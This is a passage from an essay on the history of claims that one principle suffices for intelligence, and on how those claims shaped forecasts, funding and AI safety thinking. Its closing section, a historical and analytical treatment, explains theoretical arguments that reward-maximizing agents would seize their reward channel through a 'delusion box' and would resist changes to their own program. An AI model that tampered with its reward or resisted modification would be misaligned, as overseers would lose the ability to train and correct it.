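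Early success on tasks that people find hard persuaded Newell and Simon, who had built a theorem prover, and Silver and colleagues, who had built AlphaZero. But a machine with skills that take a person years to learn may still be far from doing what a small child can do. Moravec observed that computers could play checkers like an adult long before they could see or move like a one-year-old. He explained that evolution had worked on perception and movement for so long that people don't notice how difficult they are. Success on one task is a safer guide to success on another if the new task shares the features that made the first manageable. DeepMind's method carried over from Go to chess and shogi because all three have exact rules and a clear winner, but Simon's sick-leave policy has neither.

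Another argument is that a theory must be right because nobody has a better one. Newell and Simon counted the lack of specific rivals in favour of their hypothesis, and McCarthy called logic the only game in town. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, called this the "what else could it be" defence. Dreyfus admits in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that he and his brother Stuart at first had no good answer to it. They suggested that the brain might store holograms of situations to match new situations against, but nobody had found anything like a hologram in the brain. Neural networks then gave them a real alternative. The lack of a rival is a good reason to work on a theory, since researchers have to work on something. But it is evidence for the theory only if people have tried hard to develop others, and in the 1970s few people worked on neural networks.

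Physics and biology each have a few principles that explain a great deal, so people naturally hope to find one for intelligence. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, and Friston borrowed the mathematics of free energy from physics. But a principle can explain a lot and still be no help in building anything. Natural selection explains why birds can fly, but an engineer can't use it to design a wing. The comparison with physics is justified if the principle also makes risky predictions that turn out to be right. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune about one degree from the position calculated using Newton's law. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was a similar success on a much smaller scale, though it predicted loss rather than intelligence.

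The last of the five arguments extends a trend. Moravec did this with computing power and supporters of scaling did it with loss, and both also had to guess how much intelligence a given level of either would bring. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) propose testing a trend by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test because it survived several changes of technology and many engineers worked to keep it going. OpenAI's loss curve does badly if, as seems likely, trouble inside one company kept it nearly flat for two years.

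### Misleading names and first steps

About a decade before his critique of logicism, McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned colleagues about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling it G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 understood anything. He thought "General Problem Solver" had caused needless excitement, and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. He also complained about papers that described an impressive program and then admitted that only a preliminary version existed.

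The advice to avoid suggestive names applies to sceptics too. "Autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot", a 2021 label for language models, describe a mechanism in words that imply it can't do much. Sceptics who used a meaningless label such as G0034 instead would have to find out what the system can do.

Dreyfus also warned of the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel. It is the assumption that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress along a continuous path to general intelligence. His brother compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) includes both warnings in a list of four fallacies, which developments in the five years since have severely tested.

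| Assumption that Mitchell rejects | Example | How the criticism has held up |
|---|---|---|
| A step forward on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence | People said this of Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 | Right about Deep Blue and Watson, but GPT-3 led directly to today's far more general models |
| What is easy for people is easy for machines | Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher, said in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes under a second | Still largely right about vision and movement, but Mitchell also counted conversation among the hardest tasks for machines |
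| A system has the ability that its name, or the name of a test, suggests | Machines beat people on a test called "General Language Understanding Evaluation" | Right; a name is never evidence |
| Intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body | Newell and Simon's hypothesis leaves the body out | Much weaker, since models without bodies now do a great deal of intellectual work |

GPT-3 shows that calling something a first step isn't always a fallacy. The monkey can't reach the moon by climbing taller trees, because trees only grow so tall. But OpenAI reached much more capable models by extending GPT-3's method and adding to it. In 2021 nobody could be sure whether the method would reach a limit or could be built on in this way. The best evidence that it could was that it had already worked at several model sizes and on tasks it wasn't designed for.

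Kirsh (1991) notes in *Foundations of artificial intelligence* that research programmes often leave the hard parts for later, which is another source of confidence. A single principle looks much closer to being enough if its supporters don't count what it leaves out as part of the problem. Logicists assumed that they could study thought separately from perception and movement, and that learning could wait. Lenat and Feigenbaum also treated how concepts connect to the world as a separate job. Brooks rejected both assumptions and built robots that sensed and acted without any stored concepts.

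### The record of forecasts

Armstrong and colleagues also studied how good AI predictions had been in general, using 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of the 95 put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed all showed this pattern. Leaving out dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else.

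Most of the dates were still in the future, so the similar spread doesn't prove that experts and non-experts were equally accurate. People who publish forecasts may also differ from colleagues who don't. But the experts clearly disagreed with one another, and Armstrong and colleagues had a good explanation. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on many similar cases, and people forecasting the arrival of human-level AI get no such feedback.

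Armstrong and colleagues then examined five famous predictions and tried to judge each by what people knew at the time. They separated its testable content from the rhetoric and identified its hidden assumptions. One was the 1955 proposal by McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name. The four expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. They divided the work sensibly and had more relevant experience than almost anybody. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that their forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available, yet it was very wrong. The four had assumed that because they understood a concept informally and could formalize part of it, they could formalize all of it.

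The inventor Ray Kurzweil did better by extending trends in computing. Nine volunteers checked what his 1999 book had predicted for 2009, allowing two extra years, and 42% of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true", a respectable share for such specific predictions. Like Simon, Kurzweil judged his own record poorly, counting 102 out of 108 predictions as correct in his own review.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is work that will reach the goal with enough effort, so its timing is fairly predictable. Insight requires an idea nobody has had yet, such as the one needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and its timing is hard to forecast. Anyone who claims that existing methods are enough for general intelligence is claiming that only grind remains, and must argue for that separately.

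### What researchers believed

The most prominent claims about scaling did not represent the views of most researchers. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They asked 327 recently published researchers whether scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. Only 17% agreed. On average, the same people guessed that 47% would agree, the survey's largest gap between a guess and the actual result.

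The sample covered about 5% of those eligible and was mostly academic, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Still, sampling alone can't explain a gap as large as 30 points, because the respondents were mostly guessing about people like themselves. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion had made the view seem more popular than it was.

The survey, which ran half a year before ChatGPT was released, also asked what people thought was missing. Half the respondents expected that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses, and slightly more than half expected that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. These predictions have held up poorly so far. The leading language models have no hand-built grammar, and they translate and summarize better than the systems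 that had one. The predictions could still come true, though, because they only concern "some important problems."

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked more directly about general intelligence. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would achieve it. The exact figure was 76%, combining those who answered "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The association's report, AAAI (2025), lists 475 respondents, but they chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% may be a share of a much smaller group. By then "current approaches" also included reinforcement learning for reasoning, so respondents were doubting more than the scaling hypothesis of 2020.

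Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Since then, AI systems have proved major theorems. Symbolic programs such as Lean checked many of the proofs, but language models did much of the work of finding them.

Later surveys have asked mainly about dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. To count as general intelligence, a system has to outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

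The same panel has underestimated recent progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), put the median expert's probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 60%. These are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. The event's early arrival doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, but somebody who thought it might come within a year would have given much higher odds for 2040. Unlike the experts of 1957, who were too optimistic, those of 2025 seem to have been too cautious.

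### Dreyfus on chess and common sense

Dreyfus made his case against AI in "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He had no training in the field, but Armstrong and colleagues found his criticisms "astoundingly prescient", and often right for the right reasons. He expected progress to stall after the early successes and recognized that ambiguous language, context and the unconscious side of perception would cause serious trouble.

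He went wrong when he treated difficulties as limits. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do and that people would eventually have to consider non-digital machines, but today's neural networks run on digital computers.

In 1957 Simon predicted that a program would be chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus was right in 1965 that programs played badly, but in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT. He later said that he had only described the programs of the time, which is a fair defense of his 1965 remark. By 1992 he had a fuller theory, that beginners follow rules but a grandmaster sees at once what to do. He saw no reason to think that the grandmaster was still using rules, just as people who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels don't go on using invisible ones.

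Dreyfus may well have been right that grandmasters judge positions without following rules. But in 1997 Deep Blue beat the best of them using features written by engineers and an enormous search. A theory of how people do something doesn't determine what a machine can do by another method. AlphaZero's network is closer to Dreyfus's account because it judges positions without hand-written rules, though AlphaZero also searches.

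Dreyfus's argument about common sense has held up better. He thought people's background understanding is mostly know-how, skills for dealing with things and other people, and that writing it all down as facts was hopeless. Cyc's 40 years of trying to do so support him. He also saw early on that neural networks avoided this difficulty by learning from examples. But he thought a network would need a humanlike body and humanlike needs to generalize as people do. Language models have neither, yet they handle most everyday situations sensibly, at least in words. Some of this ability may come from the bodily experience of the people who wrote their training text.

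### Limits on language models

Critics of language models have likewise made two sorts of claim. One is that current systems lack a particular ingredient, which developers may then add. The other is that a whole class of systems will never do a particular thing.

Claims of the second sort have a poor record since 2020. GPT-2 failed Bender and Koller's bear question, but the question soon stopped being difficult. In January 2022 LeCun said in a podcast that everybody knows an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would therefore never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023. People seldom state the rule, but they write about many events that depend on it. In March 2025, the robotics chapter of AAAI's report still stated that common sense "can only come from interaction" with the world, although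 language models already had a good deal of it.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-chaired the same report's chapter on reasoning, made a more useful criticism. He argued that language models can't plan by themselves and should work with an external program that checks each plan and sends back the errors. His group tested models on stacking blocks into a required arrangement. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems, but almost none when the researchers disguised them with unfamiliar words. In September 2024 the group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones.

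Kambhampati was right that the earlier models lacked something and that checking was valuable. Developers put much of the checking into training, where it supplies the reward, instead of attaching a checker to the finished model. Whether this refutes his claim that "language models can't plan" depends on whether o1-preview is the kind of model he meant. Marcus can similarly defend his view that neural networks need symbolic methods, since many systems now run programs and use proof checkers. Such a defence is fair if the critic named the missing ingredient in advance, rather than counting whatever developers added later.

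Mathematical arguments for limits on intelligence tend to prove less than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues discuss Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A program could still outperform every person in every situation a person will ever face, so the argument doesn't rule out general intelligence, even though it seems to.

Marcus has also shown how to make a sceptical claim that can fail. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

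- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus would lose the bet if AI managed three of the tasks, but Musk never accepted it. AI systems have already translated several of their own research proofs into Lean, though handling "arbitrary" proofs is a higher standard. The words "reliably" and "bug-free" in the coding task leave room for argument. The cooking task looks like Marcus's safest choice.

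## What the claims did to funding and research priorities

Musk never took Marcus's bet, but governments and companies have staked far more money on the claims. A funder who believes that one principle is enough has a reason to fund work on that principle and stop funding the alternatives. Neural network research lost its funding this way in the 1960s, after a dispute over the perceptron.

### The perceptron dispute

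Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, won the support of the US Office of Naval Research for his perceptron in July 1957. A year later, in the laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) announced the imminent birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The perceptron had a grid of light sensors, a layer of units that each received signals from randomly chosen sensors, and an output that added up the units' signals. It learned by changing how much each unit's signal counted. Rosenblatt calculated that after practice on 100 squares and 100 circles, a small perceptron would correctly identify 92% of the shapes it had already seen and 85% of new ones. He admitted that this version, left to itself, ended up giving the same response to everything.

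The navy presented the project to the press in 1958, and an Oklahoma newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Rosenblatt complained that such headlines hardly inspired scientific confidence. But Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the navy's grant, told Mikel Olazaran in an interview for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) that a government agency has to tell people what it is doing if it wants to keep their support.

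The publicity also attracted opponents. Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, argued with him at conferences. In the mid-1960s, Minsky and Papert, his colleague at MIT, began a book on what perceptrons could not do. Papert later acknowledged that some hostility was behind it. He and Minsky thought misleading attempts to apply such networks were using up money and effort.

*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) proves that a perceptron whose units each receive input from only a small circle of the picture cannot always determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. For example, a figure might have three long horizontal lines, one above another, with a short vertical stroke at each end joining the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If one stroke goes up and the other goes down, the figure is connected. If both go the same way, one line remains separate.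 No unit covers both ends, so the perceptron's total is a contribution from the left end, plus one from the right end, plus a middle part that never changes. The totals for the two connected figures therefore add up to the same number as the totals for the two disconnected ones, as in the task with red and green buttons, so no cut-off can put both connected figures above it and both disconnected ones below.

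Letting the units take input from scattered points doesn't help much. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some units would need input from many hundreds of points. Computing parity over the whole grid requires at least one unit that takes input from every point. An ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. To test whether the black points are connected, it can start at one, mark every black point joined to it, and check whether any black points remain unmarked.

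These theorems cover networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt and others already knew that extra layers could overcome such limits, but nobody had a good method for training them. For multilayer networks, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. This defends the perceptron well as a model of human vision, but less well as a general learning machine. Block also said the simple perceptron was only a first step and more complicated networks were still mostly unexplored. He was right, though he had no more proof then than Minsky and Papert did. In 1986 David Rumelhart,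 Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation, which works out how much each weight in each layer contributes to the error, could train networks with several layers.

Olazaran shows that much of the early research on neural networks had stopped before the book came out, though people often say that the book ended it. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding in 1966 and moved to robotics. Bernard Widrow at Stanford had turned to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt carried on, but he could not get money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff, who also worked at the Office of Naval Research, remembered it having about $40,000 or $50,000 to give, whereas the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. The Mansfield Amendment to the military budget for 1970 then required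 research to have a direct military use, and a Cornell colleague said that Rosenblatt's grants "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

In a 1996 article, Olazaran argued that the rise of symbolic AI as an established field, with its own funding and authority, produced the official reading of the proofs in *Perceptrons*, that neural networks could make no further progress. His account convincingly explains how people came to read a conjecture as a theorem. But he also argued that technical superiority can't explain who won, because the two sides were disputing which approach was technically superior. This gives too little weight to the lack of a method for training multilayer networks, which was an obstacle whoever controlled the grants. Funding, the number of researchers and confidence in the field all declined at about the same time, so nobody can say how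 much *Perceptrons* itself contributed to the decline.

Textbooks prolonged the neglect of neural networks. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the standard textbook of the late 1970s never mentioned them. Its main rival, published in 1983, dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. Students who learned AI from these books had little reason to ask what Minsky and Papert had actually proved.

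### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. The council published his two-month survey, with comments by other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, such as machines that read print; the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system; and, between these, the building of robots. By robots he meant any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that stack imaginary blocks. Supporters of robot building said it would supply ideas to the other two kinds of work.

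His main technical argument was that the combinatorial explosion soon cancels out any gain from a faster computer. General methods therefore fail, and programs succeed only when people put in a lot of knowledge about one kind of problem. If so, the work on robots had no general methods to pass on, and AI was not really a single field. The council could then leave automation to engineers and brain research to biologists and psychologists.

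The first part of the argument was sound, and many AI researchers agreed with it. Lighthill even praised DENDRAL for its detailed knowledge of chemistry, as Feigenbaum did. The evidence was consistent with both Feigenbaum's conclusion that AI needed much more knowledge and Lighthill's conclusion that there was little left for a general science of AI to study.

Some of Lighthill's judgments about AI's limits proved wrong. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but by the 1990s neural networks were reading the amounts on handwritten cheques. He had classed neural networks as part of the study of the brain, so his scheme would have separated the method from the engineering problem it later solved. But he was right to compare AI with ordinary engineering, because an automatic landing system built with conventional control methods already landed aircraft better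 than pilots did.

An overview published with the archived report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. But the report may have been partly a result of the council's doubts as well as a cause of the cuts. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), drawing on work by the historian Jon Agar, notes that Lighthill was given a strong indication of what the council expected him to find. Haigh goes further in another column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), and writes that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's leading centre for AI. Edinburgh had been pressing for an expensive American computer.

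Agar's own article, *What is science for?* (2020), gives another reason to doubt that the technical argument was decisive. Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He might therefore have rejected the work on robots even if its programs had handled the combinatorial explosion better.

Many histories describe an "AI winter" that spread from Britain to other countries between 1974 and 1980. Haigh doubts that it happened. Membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, while the whole society grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. These figures are good evidence that interest in AI kept growing. They are weaker evidence about funding, since joining a society costs little, and almost no evidence about Britain. Haigh accepts that the few leading American laboratories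 may have suffered. But in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, Congress prohibited ARPA from funding research without a direct link to military needs, so the report's effect on American funding cannot be separated from that law's.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

AI funding recovered in the 1980s, mainly because of Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason and communicate with people in ordinary language. The project adopted logic programming, a relative of logicism, as its "central working hypothesis" (Ueda, 2018, *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*). *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

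The plan was to run logical deductions on many processors at once, with different processors working on the separate conditions of a rule or on different rules that might apply. In 1989 the team brought a 16-processor machine to a laboratory near Chicago, and said they had a 64-processor one at home that was too heavy to bring. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* pointed out that the original plan had been for 1,000. The machine couldn't talk, and the project's leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they had expected. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the managing director, said that the main goal was now parallel processing and the programming for it, and that progress on these was very satisfactory.

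By 1992 the engineers had largely carried out their hardware plan. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund judged that the final machines, at about 100 million logical inferences per second, more than met the original speed target, and that the design could grow beyond a thousand processors. He wrote that he was judging the project by its research plan, not its vision. The speed target assumed that faster deduction is what an intelligent computer needs, and the engineers could meet it without testing that assumption.

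Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist who had reported on the project at its start, also thought it had reached its technical goals. But Shapiro (1992) admitted that he and others had hoped for proof beyond doubt that logic programming was the better approach, and for commercial products to be well on their way. The applications had shown its practicality, "but not its conclusive superiority". He attributed this partly to a lack of time, but more to the fact that the applications were developed by the project's own engineers rather than by people who needed them. This criticism is fair, but it also leaves the hypothesis unrefuted. Shapiro wanted outside groups to try the software on real problems, and agreed with other speakers that the software would die without further support.

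Ueda, who worked on the project's programming language, KL1, describes a different achievement in his later account of its "hard-won lessons". KL1 had to support many kinds of parallel program, including the machine's operating system. The team therefore had to solve general problems of how programs running at the same time should communicate and wait for one another, and Ueda traces how those ideas developed afterwards. The work was valuable, but a sponsor who had paid for a machine that could converse might not have chosen to fund it.

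The project probably changed priorities more abroad than it did in Japan. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in television and motorcycles, and called for a "space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which included a self-driving military vehicle. The MCC consortium, where Cyc began, was another response. The European Community set up ESPRIT, and Britain set up the Alvey Programme, which restored large-scale funding for AI about ten years after the Lighthill report. The combinatorial explosion was still a problem. Expert systems had become more impressive since the report, but fear of Japan did much to persuade politicians.

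Because these programmes relied on similar ideas, they ran into trouble together. DARPA ended its main work on the vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies found that expert systems needed constant upkeep, and by 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems, which were the most famous in the industry. McDermott had warned in 1984 that a collapse might leave people unable to get funding for anything connected with AI. Discussion of AI declined for two decades, and Haigh notes that researchers developed neural networks in that period under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

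### Hardware and the turn to scale

Unlike the Japanese engineers, who built hardware to suit an idea, researchers more often choose ideas that suit the hardware they can buy. Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay, arguing that an idea can win because it fits the available computers and software, even if it is not better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. People had worked out the essentials of back-propagation long before 2012, but ordinary processors were badly suited to doing huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at it. In Hooker's comparison, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later others did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

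Her argument is a good warning against treating the history of AI as a fair contest between ideas, but it is hard to test because nobody has built chips for the ideas that may have lost unfairly. Luck is also only part of the explanation. Google's researchers designed the transformer in 2017 partly so that it could process a whole text in parallel, which made it fast on graphics chips. Running well on obtainable computers is a real merit if the claim is that a method is sufficient in practice. But the advantage grows over time, since chip makers now design their products for transformers and rival methods have to compete on that hardware.

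The cost of large experiments has also shifted research from universities to companies. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Universities can still study models whose weights are public, but few can afford to repeat the training with one factor changed, which is often the only way to learn that factor's effect.

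There is some evidence that research topics have narrowed too. In 2020 Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed a large archive of papers and found that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing. Research involving companies covered a narrower range than university research and had more influence. This doesn't show that the companies caused the narrowing. If one method works much better than the others, researchers have good reason to move to it. A count of topics can also miss variety, because researchers now use the same kind of network to study translation, chemistry and robots.

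*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) traces the narrowing to benchmarking, the practice of ranking methods by their scores on shared tests. American government funders promoted it after the disappointments of the 1980s because it let them see what they were getting for their money. Benchmarking exposed weak methods quickly and let newcomers prove themselves without famous supporters. But it also puts new approaches at a disadvantage, because they usually score worse than ones that thousands of people have been improving for years. Neural networks, for example, would have scored poorly on most such tests in 1985.

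### The rivals of 2026

The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, much of it for AI. Investors have also funded people who think something other than scale is needed. The figures below come from Transformer.

| Company | Founder or head | Main principle | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (founder) | World models: learning how the world works from video and other observations | Over $1 billion |
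| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li (founder) | World models | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver (founder) | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron (co-founder) | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao (co-founder) | Language models combined with symbolic methods | $13.5 million |

Each of the three largest sums is more than twice what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation in ten years, without adjusting for inflation. The founders' reputations probably explain part of this. AMI Labs raised its money without plans to generate revenue, and Ineffable Intelligence has no product. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding. If he was right, the amount invested in self-described world-model companies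 will be a poor measure of how many people are testing the idea.

The table also exaggerates how much these companies have rejected scale. Cameron describes today's general-purpose world models as roughly at the stage of GPT-2, and they will need far more data to improve. That data is harder to get than text, so some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Unreasonable Labs, whose approach is furthest from the standard one, has raised about a seventieth as much as Ineffable Intelligence.

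Some of the companies that spend the most on scale are also looking for alternatives. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that general intelligence still needs one or two big ideas, which gives him a reason to fund more than larger versions of existing models. But outsiders can't tell how much these companies spend on alternatives, or which ones they have tried and dropped.

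### Costs and benefits of concentration

The clearest harm from backing one principle is that other ideas may go unexplored. It is hard to estimate how much this delayed neural networks. The mathematics of back-propagation is not difficult, and the first convincing demonstrations ran on the computers of the 1980s, so a larger research community might well have found a way to train networks with several layers in the 1970s. Practical use also depended on better hardware and more data. Yovits doubted that a bigger grant would have helped Rosenblatt much, because the components for a large machine didn't exist yet. Neural networks became the dominant method for image recognition only in 2012, with graphics chips and more than a million labelled pictures. The neglect therefore probably set basic research back many years, but it may have delayed practical use by much less.

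On the other hand, concentrating funding on one approach can give a claim a real test. Denicoff recalled that researchers had often told him one more year, or one more million dollars, would have been enough. No one knows whether that was true of Rosenblatt's large perceptron, because nobody paid for it. Cyc far overran its budget, and the extra money was not enough. The scaling hypothesis has had the most expensive test, and without that spending people would still be arguing about whether much larger language models could do more than produce fluent text.

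The Fifth Generation project's sponsors got the machines they had paid for, but little evidence about whether logic programming was the right basis for intelligent computers. They could have learned more by setting a few tasks in advance, such as answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and giving some of the money to a team using a different method on ordinary computers. Spending on scale has a similar weakness, because developers change a model's size, data and training together.

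Continuing some research on a neglected idea costs much less than testing a favoured one at full scale. A few researchers, including Stephen Grossberg, kept working on neural networks through the 1970s with little support from the rest of AI. When faster computers and better training methods arrived in the 1980s, some people still knew enough about neural networks to use them.

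## What the claims did to thinking about AI safety

A belief about what produces intelligence suggests what might go wrong with an intelligent machine. In the 2000s, people who worried about very capable machines had none to study, so several studied AIXI, the mathematical agent that combines ideal prediction with the pursuit of reward. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel, so its users could no longer train it through that channel.

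### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) develops a similar argument for agents modelled on AIXI. Each agent has a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets it alter its inputs before it receives them. For example, a robot has one if it can reprogram the hardware that issues its reward.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent earns $\bar r$ on average by doing its job, and it believes with probability $P$ that it has a delusion box. If it sets the box to report a reward of 1 for ever, it can expect at least $P$. If it ignores the box, it can expect at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, and even this generously assumes that the job would pay a perfect 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

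$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.5 by working will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assumed that an agent could become as sure as it needed to be by exploring. They compared four kinds of agent.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Total reward | Fixes its reward at 1 |
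| Goal-seeking | The chance of observing that a goal has been reached, preferably soon | Shows itself the goal as already reached |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its input | Makes its input predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses it can rule out | Mostly leaves it alone, because it learns nothing from input it wrote itself |

The prediction-seeking agent behaves much like an animal that hides in a dark room to avoid surprise. A language model in pretraining can't do this, because it doesn't choose its data. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids deluding itself, but it might take apart something valuable just to learn how it works.

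In a second version, the environment contains the agent's own program and can rewrite it. Ring and Orseau considered a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always gets a reward of 0. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because once its reward is fixed at 1, it can lose reward only if its program is changed. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments about the delusion box look formal but are not complete proofs.

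AIXI can't represent a world that contains AIXI, so it was a poor guide to agents that are part of their own world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, made such agents a main research topic. Its researchers asked how an agent can reason about a world larger than itself, plan changes to its own program, and avoid creating subprograms with different goals. They produced some interesting theory, including a method for giving sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, but little that developers could apply to neural networks.

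### Learning what people value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, concluded that agents built to maximize reward would often work at cross-purposes to people, because their goal is the reward and not what people want. He proposed value learners, which are uncertain about what they should maximize and look for evidence. A value learner scores a possible history of the world, $h$, as

$$V(h)=\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

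Each $U$ scores histories according to one hypothesis about what people want, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability of that hypothesis given everything that happens in $h$.

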